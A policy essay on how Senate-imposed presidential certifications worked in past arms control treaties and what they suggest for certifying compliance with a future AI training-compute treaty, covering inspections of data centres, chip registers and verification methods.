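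The uranium plant went ahead partly because officials deferred the laboratory, which they told GAO they did to free money for higher priorities, including the plant. In 2010 Kyl complained that the plant's completion date had slipped from 2020 to 2024. GAO (2025) reported that it would cost $10.35 billion and reach full operation in 2034. Successive presidents kept requesting the money, as Obama had said he would, but the country still did not have the plant the senators wanted.

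### Promises about bombers, missiles and missile defence

Obama's promise in condition 11 lasted longer. The arms control analyst Reif put the planned spending on delivery systems at $100 billion over ten years. Even in the tight 2013 budget, the administration requested money for a new bomber, submarine and cruise missile, and for a study of a new land-based missile, though it delayed the first submarine by two years. Senator Jeff Sessions, who had voted against the treaty, said the Pentagon had kept its commitment "with minimal change". Later presidents of both parties continued the programmes.

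Obama's promise of new weapons was easier to keep because he had given no dates, numbers or sums for them. But the armed forces also wanted the weapons and had their own supporters in Congress. The plutonium laboratory had less support once the agency in charge of it said it could manage without it. An AI inspectorate might have no supporters at all when a President first promises one, so a certified intention to create it would be more likely to be abandoned, like the laboratory, than carried out, like the bomber.

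Under condition 14, Obama certified a policy of continuing missile defence, including "all phases" of a plan for Europe. About two years later, in March 2013, his administration dropped the fourth phase, which depended on an interceptor that did not yet exist, and announced more interceptors for Alaska. It could still say that it was improving missile defence, although it no longer planned to complete every phase it had certified.

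### The promise to seek talks on tactical weapons

New START limited long-range weapons but not tactical ones. Senators said Russia had ten times as many tactical weapons as the United States, and supporters hoped the treaty would lead to a second agreement covering them. Senator Bob Casey told the Senate that a world with New START "means the beginning of a conversation with the Russians." Condition 12 required a certified promise that the United States would "seek to initiate" negotiations on tactical weapons within a year.

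American officials raised the subject of tactical nuclear weapons, but Russia declined, arguing that the United States should first bring home the nuclear bombs it kept in Europe. In June 2023, Vladimir Putin said that the first Russian tactical warheads had arrived in Belarus. The two countries had still reached no agreement on tactical weapons when New START expired.

Obama still kept his word, because he had promised only to try. The condition also required a yearly report on what the government had done and why there was still no agreement, so a President could not quietly drop the subject. But the reports went to American senators, who already wanted the talks, and put no pressure on Moscow. Senators may well attach a similar clause to an AI treaty to cover whatever the negotiators leave out, such as military models. New START suggests that such a clause would produce only yearly explanations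 of why there was no agreement, unless China had its own reasons to negotiate.

### Certifying that Russia complied

Condition 10 required the President, each January, either to certify that Russia was complying or to discuss its violations in detail. The second option let him report violations without breaching the condition himself. If the condition had allowed only a certificate of compliance, a President who wanted to stay in the treaty would have had a reason to overlook small violations.

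On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it would not let them resume, and later it postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance because Russia was violating its duty to allow inspections and had failed to convene the commission in time.

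The condition produced honest information, but slowly. Russia's refusal had already been public for more than five months. The delay would matter more under a limit on AI training, because a developer can complete a large training run in a few months. If the President certified compliance every January, a developer could train a prohibited model and put it to use between two certificates.

Nothing suggests that the American finding changed Russia's behaviour. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits on weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, it withheld its half-yearly data on nuclear forces in March, and in June it stopped sending most notifications and flight data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It too stayed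 within the limits on weapons.

The executive chose these countermeasures itself. Condition 10 set no consequence for a failure to certify, and the missing certificate did not release the United States from the treaty. The treaty continued for its last three years without inspections or a certificate of Russian compliance. Washington and Moscow had already used the one extension it allowed, for five years from 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but the two governments did not formally agree to this before New START expired on 5 February 2026.

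### Promises made in 1963 and 1997

The safeguards that accompanied the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty have a better record than most of New START's promises. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards: an energetic programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better means of detecting foreign tests. John F. Kennedy promised these in a letter to the Senate's leaders, and the Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19.

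Later presidents largely honoured the assurances, even though the resolution did not include them as conditions. The United States carried out roughly 700 more tests before it stopped in 1992, about twice as many as it had run before the treaty. It kept its laboratories strong and launched satellites to watch for nuclear explosions. Only its readiness to test in the atmosphere declined, in the 1970s. The legal form of the promises mattered less than the support for them, because the military and the laboratories wanted most of what Kennedy had promised and Congress was willing to pay for it.

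In 1997 the Senate obtained a promise that President Bill Clinton did not want to carry out. It was considering the Flank Document, which adjusted limits on tanks and other conventional forces at the edges of Europe. Republican senators used the occasion to settle a separate dispute over which countries had inherited the Soviet Union's place in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The resolution approving the Flank Document required Clinton to certify that he would submit any agreement adding parties to the ABM Treaty for the Senate's advice and consent. The Senate voted on 14 May, one day before the deadline for bringing the Flank Document into force, so Clinton had almost no time to bargain, and he gave the certification.

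That September Clinton's administration signed an agreement naming Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. Many Republicans wanted to vote it down, hoping to end the ABM Treaty with it, and the administration said it would wait to submit the agreement to the Senate until Russia had ratified START II, another nuclear treaty. The Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, but Clinton left office in January 2001 without submitting the agreement. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

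Clinton had certified that he would submit the succession agreement, but he had not committed to a deadline, so the Senate never got the vote it wanted. The Senate still had some protection, because the agreement never took effect and Clinton could not have completed it alone without openly breaking his word. The certification was more effective at preventing him from acting without the Senate than at making him act. For an AI treaty, a promise not to raise the cap on training without the Senate's approval would be easier to police than a promise to propose a stricter cap at some later date.

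### Intentions, acts and facts

A certificate of intention describes what an official plans on the day he signs it, so later events cannot make it false. That is why the argument over the plutonium laboratory never produced a clear answer. To show that Obama had certified falsely, Kyl would have had to prove that Obama had not meant it when he signed in February 2011.

When an official certifies an act, he states that the government has done something, which others can usually check. If the Senate wanted an inspectorate for AI data centres, it could require the President to certify that he had sent Congress a draft law and a budget request for a stated sum, not just that he intended to send them. He could send both within weeks, and any senator could confirm this by reading them.

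Kerry's objection still applies, because Congress may not appropriate the money the President requests. The Senate could require the President to certify, before the treaty takes effect, that the inspectorate has its money and staff. That condition would be much stronger, but it would also let the House of Representatives block a treaty on which it has no vote by refusing the funds. A reasonable compromise would require the President to request the money before entry into force and to certify each year afterwards what he had asked for, what Congress had provided and how many inspectors were at work.

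Certificates of fact concern things the official may not control, such as whether Russia is complying or whether American intelligence can detect a breakout. These facts can change, so a certificate given before entry into force soon loses its value. Condition 2 rightly required a new one each year. That certificate covered American intelligence "in conjunction with" the treaty's own verification activities, so it should have become harder to sign once the inspections stopped. Condition 5 could safely require a single certificate because it concerned the meaning of a text that would change only by amendment.

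A drafter could therefore ask for acts before the treaty enters into force, while the President still needs something from the Senate, and for facts at intervals afterwards. Statements of intention are most useful where no act is yet possible, and only if they come with a date by which the President must report what he did. The Senate put a date and a yearly report into condition 12 but left both out of condition 13, the one that gave rise to the argument over a broken promise.

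### Whether the conditions secured restraint

Most of New START's conditions did not require the United States to limit its weapons further. Conditions 9, 11 and 13 concerned spending on nuclear forces, and condition 14 protected missile defence. Condition 3 discouraged the President from making certain cuts before the treaty took effect. The conditions on monitoring and compliance came closer to enforcement, but they dealt with Russia's conduct and the President's reports to the Senate about it.

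The spending promises may have won votes. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes. Democrats and their independent allies supplied 58, so it needed at least seven Republicans and got thirteen. Corker called the treaty and the modernisation commitments one "body of work" that made his decision easy. Johnny Isakson thanked the treaty's managers for settling the questions of modernisation and missile defence. Kyl and Thune, who had pressed for the spending conditions, voted no. Other Republicans may have found it easier to vote yes once Kyl had obtained his terms, but we cannot tell from the vote alone how many would have voted no without them.

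Senators also disagreed about whether the treaty had led to the modernisation funding. Corker said the country would not have had the modernisation commitments without the treaty. Kyl called modernisation "independent of the ratification of the treaty", and D'Agostino said the plans were essential whether or not the Senate approved the treaty. Corker's account is more plausible for the timing and size of the plan, since the administration added more than $4 billion to its five-year budget while it was seeking Republican votes.

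The 1963 safeguards had a more direct effect on what a treaty restrained. The test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the promise of vigorous underground testing helped weapons development continue at full speed. An AI treaty that capped training compute could have a similar result. Senators worried about falling behind China might demand, as a condition of ratification, a certified programme to make models below the cap as capable as possible, through better algorithms or heavier use of computing power after training. Both governments could then obey the cap while their systems became steadily more capable.

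## Extending conditions to private companies

Obama's certifications of New START's conditions concerned his own government's missiles, laboratories and budgets. Most arms treaties limit weapons that governments own, so officials can check their own side's compliance by ordering a count. But companies train the most advanced AI models in data centres that they or other companies own, and a President has no similar way to find out what happens there. Two earlier agreements, one on chemical weapons and one on nuclear inspections, also applied to private industry, and the Senate attached conditions to both about what inspectors could do on American soil.

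### Inspecting chemical companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making and possessing chemical weapons. Many of the chemicals used in them also have industrial uses, so companies must declare plants that handle listed chemicals and accept routine visits from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body. A member state that suspects cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not.

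The Senate took up the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 with a resolution that contained 33 conditions. On 23 April it adopted 28 of them together and left the other five open to motions to strike them. The 28 conditions, printed in the Congressional Record (1997), cover subjects from the use of tear gas to a $25 million limit on American dues. Four deal directly with private industry.

| Condition | When due | What the President had to do |
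|---|---|---|
| 9 | Before ratification, then yearly | Certify that limits on the most tightly controlled chemicals were not significantly harming legitimate business |
| 16 | If an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and causes it a loss | Notify Congress within 30 days, then certify within 270 days that the employee has lost immunity from legal action |
| 18 | Before ratification | Certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory |
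| 28 | Before ratification | Certify that the government would obtain a search warrant whenever a company refused an inspection |

Condition 28 was meant to protect the constitutional right against unreasonable searches. It required officials to get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection of a declared plant. A judge can grant this kind of warrant without evidence of wrongdoing if the inspection follows a reasonable plan. For a challenge inspection, officials needed a criminal warrant, based on probable cause and describing the place to be searched and the things to be seized.

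The criminal standard would be hard to meet in a dispute over AI. If China asked to inspect an American data centre and the owner refused, American officials would have to persuade a judge that there was probable cause. The best evidence might be Chinese intelligence that Beijing would not hand over. A criminal warrant also requires a suspected crime, so Congress would first have to make it a crime to train a model above the treaty's limit. The administrative standard would suit routine visits to declared data centres much better.

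The rule on samples protected trade secrets, because a foreign laboratory might learn from a sample how a company makes its products. In an AI inspection, the equivalent of a sample might be a copy of a training run's logs or some of a model's parameters. Companies would have good reason to keep these in the country, but China would almost certainly demand the same rule. American inspectors would then have to do all their analysis in China, probably on equipment that Chinese officials had supplied or examined.

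Condition 9 would be difficult to copy in an AI treaty. The chemicals it covered had few commercial uses, so a President could honestly say that the limits did little harm to business. A cap on training compute, however, would restrict what the largest AI companies most want to do. A President who had to certify each year that the cap caused them no significant harm would soon have to either certify something false or withhold the certification.

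### Five conditions that would have kept the United States out

Senator Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, supported the convention with all 33 conditions and described the disputed ones to the Senate. They would have required Russia to ratify the convention and comply with earlier agreements on destroying chemical weapons. They would also have required states such as Libya, Syria, Iraq and North Korea to join. The United States would have had to refuse inspectors from states that sponsored terrorism and prevent other members from using the convention to justify selling chemical technology to Iran. The last condition would have required a certificate that the United States had high confidence that it could detect significant violations.

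Grams called the motions to strike these conditions "killer amendments" and said he might vote against the convention if they passed. The convention's supporters thought the conditions would block US ratification. The convention was due to take effect on 29 April, with or without the United States, and no President could have got Russia to ratify in less than a week. The Senate struck out all five conditions on 24 April and approved the convention by 74 votes to 26.

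The supporters were right about most of these conditions. Russia ratified that November, so waiting for it might have delayed ratification by only months, but North Korea has still not joined, so a President bound by that condition could never have ratified. Bill Clinton also could not have honestly signed the certificate on verification, because one of the 28 agreed conditions referred to the intelligence community's "low level of confidence" in its ability to monitor compliance. But he could have met the condition on inspectors by adopting a policy, because the convention already let a member refuse individual inspectors.

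A condition that the other side must ratify does little harm in a treaty between two countries, because they can exchange instruments of ratification at the same moment, but in a treaty open to all countries it gives every named country a veto. Conditions that depend on companies carry the same danger. If the Senate required the President to certify that every leading American developer had opened its data centres to inspectors, one company could hold up an AI treaty by refusing to admit them. A safer condition would require a law that allows the government to enter the data centres.

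### Joining before the law was ready

Clinton ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, the day after the Senate's vote. He could supply the certificates so quickly because they mostly described American policy or the meaning of the treaty, much as Obama's did in 2011. He certified that the government would obtain warrants for inspections. Congress had not yet passed a law to set up the procedure, and none of the 28 conditions required it to do so.

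Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, about eighteen months later. The government then had to write regulations, and American companies did not begin submitting declarations and receiving inspectors until 2000. For three years the United States could not fully apply the treaty to its own chemical industry, while other members were already admitting inspectors to theirs.

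The act also added exemptions. It allows the President to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such general right. It also wrote into law the Senate's rule against sending samples abroad, and exempted companies from reporting some mixtures with low concentrations of listed chemicals. Amy Smithson and Jonathan Tucker, both specialists in chemical weapons, criticised the exemptions because other governments could copy them. A country that was hiding a weapons programme could cite national security to refuse a challenge inspection, and the United States would find it hard to object because its own law allows the same refusal.

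The damage the exemptions did is hard to judge. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so nobody tested the President's power to refuse one. Governments may have had other reasons for not asking, such as the fear of accusing another member and finding nothing. But under an AI treaty with China, each side would rely much more on inspections, because neither could expect many other members to put pressure on a cheat. If an American law let the President turn inspectors away from any data centre he chose, Beijing would want the same power.

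### Nuclear inspections and a five-year wait

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. After discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991, it drew up an Additional Protocol under which countries declare many more sites and admit inspectors at short notice. The United States already had nuclear weapons and did not have to accept these inspections, but it signed its own version in 1998 to encourage others. The law that implements it, reproduced in OpenJurist's *22 USC 8101*, describes American participation as "completely voluntary".

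The American version of the protocol contains a national security exclusion, which lets the government keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States has "sole discretion" over when to use it. Where inspectors are allowed in, the government can use "managed access", controlling what they see so that they can do their work without learning military or commercial secrets. George W. Bush relied on both protections when he asked the Senate to approve the protocol (Bush 2002, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

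The Senate consented on 31 March 2004 with two conditions, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2004). Before ratifying, the President had to certify that several tasks would be complete within 180 days of the United States depositing its instrument of ratification:

- regulations on the national security exclusion would be in force
- agencies would be following agreed guidance on managed access
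- staff at declared sites of national security significance would have had security and counterintelligence training
- officials would have assessed what inspectors might learn at sensitive sites (the "site vulnerability assessments").

These conditions are better drafted than Obama's promise to build a plutonium laboratory, because each had a deadline and concerned work that the executive could do with little outside help. But they were all meant to protect secrets from inspectors, and the Senate did not ask for a certificate that inspectors would see enough to do their job. That made sense for this agreement. Assistant Secretary of State Susan Burk said that inspections in the United States served the "political purpose" of showing support for the wider system, according to the Arms Control Association. A Pentagon official, Mark Esper, stressed that the exclusion allowed the government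 to turn inspectors away "anytime, anyplace".

The protocol took effect on 6 January 2009, nearly five years after the Senate's vote. The certificates explain only part of the delay. The government needed a statute to make companies declare their activities and admit inspectors, and the Bush administration would not ratify without one. It sent Congress a draft in November 2003, and Senator Richard Lugar introduced it that December. Congress did not pass it until December 2006, as part of a law on nuclear cooperation with India. Agencies then had to assign responsibilities, assess sites and write rules for companies. The Commerce Department published its rules in October 2008.

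The President could not safely sign until then. Bush's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Certifying Actions Related to the Protocol Additional* repeated the Senate's wording almost exactly and promised that everything would be ready within the 180 days. He could have made that promise in 2004, but if he had also ratified then, the deadline would have passed long before Congress gave the government the powers it needed.

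Congress also made the list of inspected sites slow to change. An understanding attached to the Senate's consent requires the President to notify Congress before adding a site and to certify that the addition will not harm national security. Congress then has sixty days to disapprove. The wait matters little for a uranium plant that will operate for decades, but if a similar rule applied to AI, a company could complete much of a training run in a new data centre before inspectors were allowed to visit.

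The United States joined the chemical convention promptly but did not fully apply it to industry for three years. It had the nuclear protocol's inspection rules ready when it joined, but took nearly five years to join. Either delay would be serious for AI, where companies replace their best models within months. Congress could avoid both by passing the inspection law at the same time as it approves the treaty, which is easier if it approves the agreement by statute. It could also tell agencies to start assessing what an inspector might learn at data centres while the treaty is still being negotiated, since these assessments do not depend on the final text.

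### What the government can find out about AI developers

An official certifying that American companies are complying with a limit on AI training would currently have to rely mostly on what the companies chose to tell him. The most prominent federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it would involve a great deal of self-policing.

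In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, examined the accord's wording. The companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Government lawyers would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use the firmer word "will" only when they commit to meeting regularly to set standards and best practices. A President could truthfully certify that six companies had signed the accord, but could not infer from the accord that any of them had limited a training run.

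State laws are firmer than the accord. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for audits from 2028. Developers can face penalties for breaking these laws, so a report filed under them is better evidence than a statement made under the accord.

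These laws would still give a President only limited help with a treaty. The reports go first to state officials, who do not work for him. A developer can comply with California's law while training a model of any size, as long as it publishes and follows its plan. Audits will be more useful if auditors can see how much computing power a company used, though an auditor's word may not be enough for a certificate. Trump has also opposed state regulation of AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so his administration might rely on a law for its certificate while asking a judge to strike it down.

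In 2023 President Joe Biden required developers, by executive order, to report large training runs. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute about industrial supplies for defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later President could try the same approach, but a treaty partner would have little reason to trust a reporting rule that the next President could cancel on taking office.

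Intelligence agencies are unlikely to fill the gap. They can watch Chinese data centres with satellites and intercept Chinese communications, but American law restricts how they collect information on companies at home. A President might therefore know more about a suspicious building in Inner Mongolia than about one in Texas, and could have weaker grounds for certifying American compliance than for certifying China's.

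### Giving inspectors the power to enter

The chemical and nuclear laws suggest that Congress would have to require companies to declare large data centres and training runs, with penalties for false declarations. Officials would need the power to demand records and to enter declared sites with an administrative warrant. Congress would also have to keep what inspectors learned confidential, because companies will resist any system that might reveal their methods to competitors. Inspectors would need these powers before they could measure anything on site, though what they could measure there is a separate problem.

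Some companies might agree to inspections without being compelled. Condition 28 of the chemical resolution required a warrant only if a company withheld consent, so an agreement signed in advance could avoid the need for one. CFIUS's agreements with companies show how to make such consent enforceable. By law, they must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Companies accept them because the committee can otherwise recommend that the President block the deal. The government has comparable leverage over AI developers that want federal contracts or permission to export advanced chips, and could require them to admit inspectors in return.

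Contracts would be quicker than legislation and might provide useful experience while Congress worked on a bill. But they would bind only the companies that signed them. The White House Accord lacks the signatures of Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the data centres where other companies train their models. A developer that meant to exceed the cap would also be the least likely to sign, and could give up its government contracts if it expected to earn more from the model. A President relying on contracts could certify the conduct of only those companies that had accepted inspection.

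A national security exclusion would cause more trouble for an AI treaty than it did for the nuclear protocol. The IAEA did not need to inspect American weapons plants, because everyone knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, whereas China would want to inspect American data centres because it did not know what companies were training there. The same data centre may serve the Pentagon and a commercial developer on the same day. If a single defence contract excluded the whole building, companies could easily avoid inspection, and so could their Chinese competitors. The exclusion would do less harm if it covered only particular military work and let inspectors check the total computing power used at the site.

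### Letting each government choose how to cover companies

Negotiators have already had to decide how far an AI treaty should apply to private companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires AI systems to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit AI training. Its treatment of companies shows what governments accept when they cannot agree on a common rule.

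Article 3, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), applies the convention fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's main obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

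The American position in the talks helps explain this flexibility. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that the Biden administration pushed for a treaty covering only public uses of AI. Congress had not decided how to regulate companies, and American negotiators did not want to get ahead of it. Without a domestic law, they also had less to offer other countries. The European Union could accept a loose text because its own AI Act would bind companies anyway.

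The declarations made so far vary. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the European Union will apply the main obligations to companies through the AI Act. Norway also promised to apply them but did not name a law. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not specify any. The database lists no declaration by the United States, which signed on the first day and could still make one if it ratified.

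A government that chose other measures could satisfy the convention by doing very little. In a report explaining the text, the Council of Europe (2024) says that measures can be non-binding and can include "industry agreements to facilitate self-regulation". The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but on that reading an American President could cite the White House Accord as one such measure. He could then certify that he had met his duty to address risks from private companies, even though none of them had any new legal obligation.

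The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe in July 2026 and the Dutch database in October both listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The European Union is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards the three. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, suggests that signing improves a government's reputation, while ratification brings parliamentary votes and possibly new domestic rules. The only party to have ratified is also the one that already had a comprehensive AI law. This is weak evidence because it is a single case, but it is consistent with the American experience with the nuclear protocol.

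The convention would not help to enforce a training cap even if it were in force. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, and that exclusion would cover many training runs. China has not signed the convention.

Article 3 of the convention lets each government choose how to cover private companies. If a President did submit the convention to the Senate, senators could make that choice a condition of their consent without asking any other country to renegotiate. They could require the President to declare that the main obligations will apply to companies, and to certify before ratifying which statute gives him the power to enforce them. They would also need to bar him from changing the declaration later without the Senate's approval, because the convention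 would otherwise let him weaken the declaration by notifying the Council of Europe.

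## Deciding which facts about AI an official can certify

Even with the legal power to enter data centres, inspectors may not learn enough for an official to sign a truthful certificate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how, under New START, the host country opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. Nobody can count a country's AI models this way, so a treaty would have to limit something else that inspectors can count, or officials will have little to certify.

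### How AI systems differ from missiles and warheads

AI is harder to certify than missiles partly because it is privately owned, but more because it has civilian uses. Long-range missiles have no commercial use, so an inspector who finds more than a treaty allows has found a violation. But companies use the same AI chips to serve customers and to train new models, so finding 10,000 of them may not reveal a violation.

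Uranium is a closer comparison, because it can fuel a power station or a bomb. The IAEA deals with this by checking each country's accounts of its nuclear material. If the material matches the accounts, inspectors know most of what they need to know. But inspectors could find every AI chip where it should be and still not know what the chips had computed the month before. Baker found nothing in nuclear arms control that resembles checking how someone has used a computer.

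AI models are also hard to count and easy to copy. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which anyone with access can duplicate. A country that cuts up a missile in front of inspectors has one missile fewer, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may still have another copy. A certificate that a banned model no longer exists would therefore provide very little assurance.

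AI also changes faster than weapons do. New START's limits on missiles and warheads still made sense when the treaty expired after fifteen years. A limit on training compute would weaken much sooner, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power, and manufacturers keep making more and faster chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues think no fixed limit is likely to hold indefinitely.

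*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growth in computing power affects a pause in frontier AI development. As the pause goes on, a country that secretly resumes work needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In the model, the agreement holds until month 25.5 with verified safety research on both sides, and until month 31.8 with monitoring at half the cost. The months depend on the model's assumptions, but the trend matters for certification because the same evidence of compliance gives less protection each year.

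An AI model's dangerous capabilities are also hard to detect from outside. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and the international monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Uranium enrichment centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can collect some distance away. An AI data centre gives off heat, like any large computing facility, but the heat doesn't show what a model can do. Other governments might infer a model's capabilities later from a country's economic or military performance. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that cyber operations and further AI research may be difficult to detect, and these are two of the uses a rival would fear most.

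A sceptic could conclude from this that certification cannot work for AI, because the facts an official can certify hardly matter. The treaty would exist to prevent dangerous capabilities, but nobody can count the files those capabilities come from or see the ideas that improve them. An official can check how many chips a building contains, but that number becomes a worse measure of danger every year. Scher and Thiergart accept part of this argument. They treat the size of a training run as a rough proxy for risk today but doubt that it will remain good enough, because they expect much of the danger to come from further training of finished models and from how people run them.

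### Counting chips instead of models

The best argument that an official can certify facts about AI is that AI still depends on physical things. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than twenty factories make the leading chips, and those factories rely on a few suppliers for essential machines. Baker points out that this supply chain is much more concentrated than the one for uranium. The chips are housed in large buildings with high-capacity power connections. Baker estimated that there were between 100 and 1,000 large data centres in the world in 2023. For comparison, the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year.

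Inspectors can check a register of chips without examining every one. They pick chips at random from the list and ask the operator to produce them. If the list has *N* chips and *k* of them are missing or altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips contains at least one of these is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If a register lists 2 million chips and 10,000 are missing, checking a sample of 460 would have a 90 percent chance of revealing that some are gone. Baker considered a much harder case, with 2.5 billion chips in the world. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year to detect a violation that required 100,000 chips, or 580,000 to detect one that required only 10,000. Even the larger number is only about four times the number of items that Baker estimates IAEA inspectors examine in nuclear stocktakings each year.

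Sampling checks only the chips on the list, so it cannot find chips that a country never registered. Electricity is weaker evidence than chips because many industries use a lot of it. A large power connection could belong to an aluminium smelter, for example.

Counting chips also makes copying less of a problem, since running a copied model for millions of users takes many chips. However, a small group might need only a few chips to do serious harm with such a model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap and limit most of their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

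The sceptic is still right that a count of chips does not measure danger. Baker and colleagues propose a more modest purpose for verification, which is to watch the most advanced models closely so that governments can prepare defences before many others can build similar ones. If that is the purpose, a limit on compute is worth certifying for a few years, and drafters should set a date for revising the limit.

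### Methods that work now and methods still in development

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses AI compute at scale. Three use equipment. Security features built into chips can record what the chips run, and network taps can read the data passing between chips. Sensors can measure physical signs such as power use, which analysts compare with the work the operator declared. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

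The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, because they need no new technology and a large AI project has many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but they cannot say how often these methods would catch cheating. A government could confine a secret project to a small group of carefully vetted people. There will also be fewer people to interview as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

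Simple physical checks could also begin soon. Scher and Thiergart estimated that within a year governments could set up a register of chips, count the chips in declared data centres and use satellites to look for new data centres. Inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access. For example, a camera pointed at a row of servers can show that nobody has removed a chip, even if the chip cannot report its own location. The difficulty is political, since both governments would have to let foreign inspectors put cameras in buildings that hold some of their most valuable secrets.

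Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the equipment-based methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Some current Nvidia chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which can let two parties run an agreed test on a model without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute has used technology of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic. But Nvidia did not design the feature to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a government that wanted to cheat could attempt them because it would have the chips in its own buildings.

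In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take at least two years to develop AI chips secure enough to report their own location reliably. A faster option would be to seal a separate secure processor in a tamper-proof box with each existing chip. They thought this might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. These estimates depend on someone doing the work, so they don't show that such devices are ready in December 2026.

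Research published in 2026 has helped most with checking declared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way, without relying on a processor that both sides trust, to collect evidence of what a group of AI chips has done. Inspectors could use this evidence to check that a declared site did the work its operator reported and nothing else. The method does not attempt to find undeclared chips.

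*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements, and notes that Scher and Thiergart's proposal alone lists up to a hundred. The number of measures isn't evidence that any of them would survive a capable government's attempt to defeat it. An official who relies on one of them in a certificate should be able to tell senators who has tried to break it and what happened.

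### Which statements an official could sign

The table ranks five statements that a treaty might require an official to certify, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Statement | Evidence he would need | Could he sign it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip register is complete | Factory, sales and customs records, with random inspections | Not yet, but within about a year for newly made chips; much less safely for old ones |
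| Declared sites ran no training above the limit | Operators' logs, checks on how the chips are connected, interviews | Only with extensive access to the sites |
| No undeclared large site exists | Chip records, satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers | Only as a judgment with a stated level of confidence |
| A model lacks a given capability | Thorough tests on the right model | No, though he could certify the test results |
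| No banned research took place | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | No, though he could certify what investigators did |

The President should certify these facts in separate statements, because a government that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to notice. Baker and colleagues reason that the overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting one where verification is weakest. If a President had to sign a single statement that China was complying, he could be no more certain of it than he was about hidden sites or secret research. With separate statements, he could sign the ones he had evidence for and tell the Senate which ones he lacked evidence for.

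A chip register comes first because officials can check it against records that companies already keep. They can compare a factory's output with its purchases of materials, then follow the chips through customs to the buyer. But millions of AI chips were in use before anyone proposed a register, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. An official could therefore certify that the register covers every chip made or imported since a certain date, and report separately how many older chips he has found and how many he thinks exist. To certify this about China, an American official would need access to Chinese factories and their records, because American customs data don't cover chips made and sold inside China.

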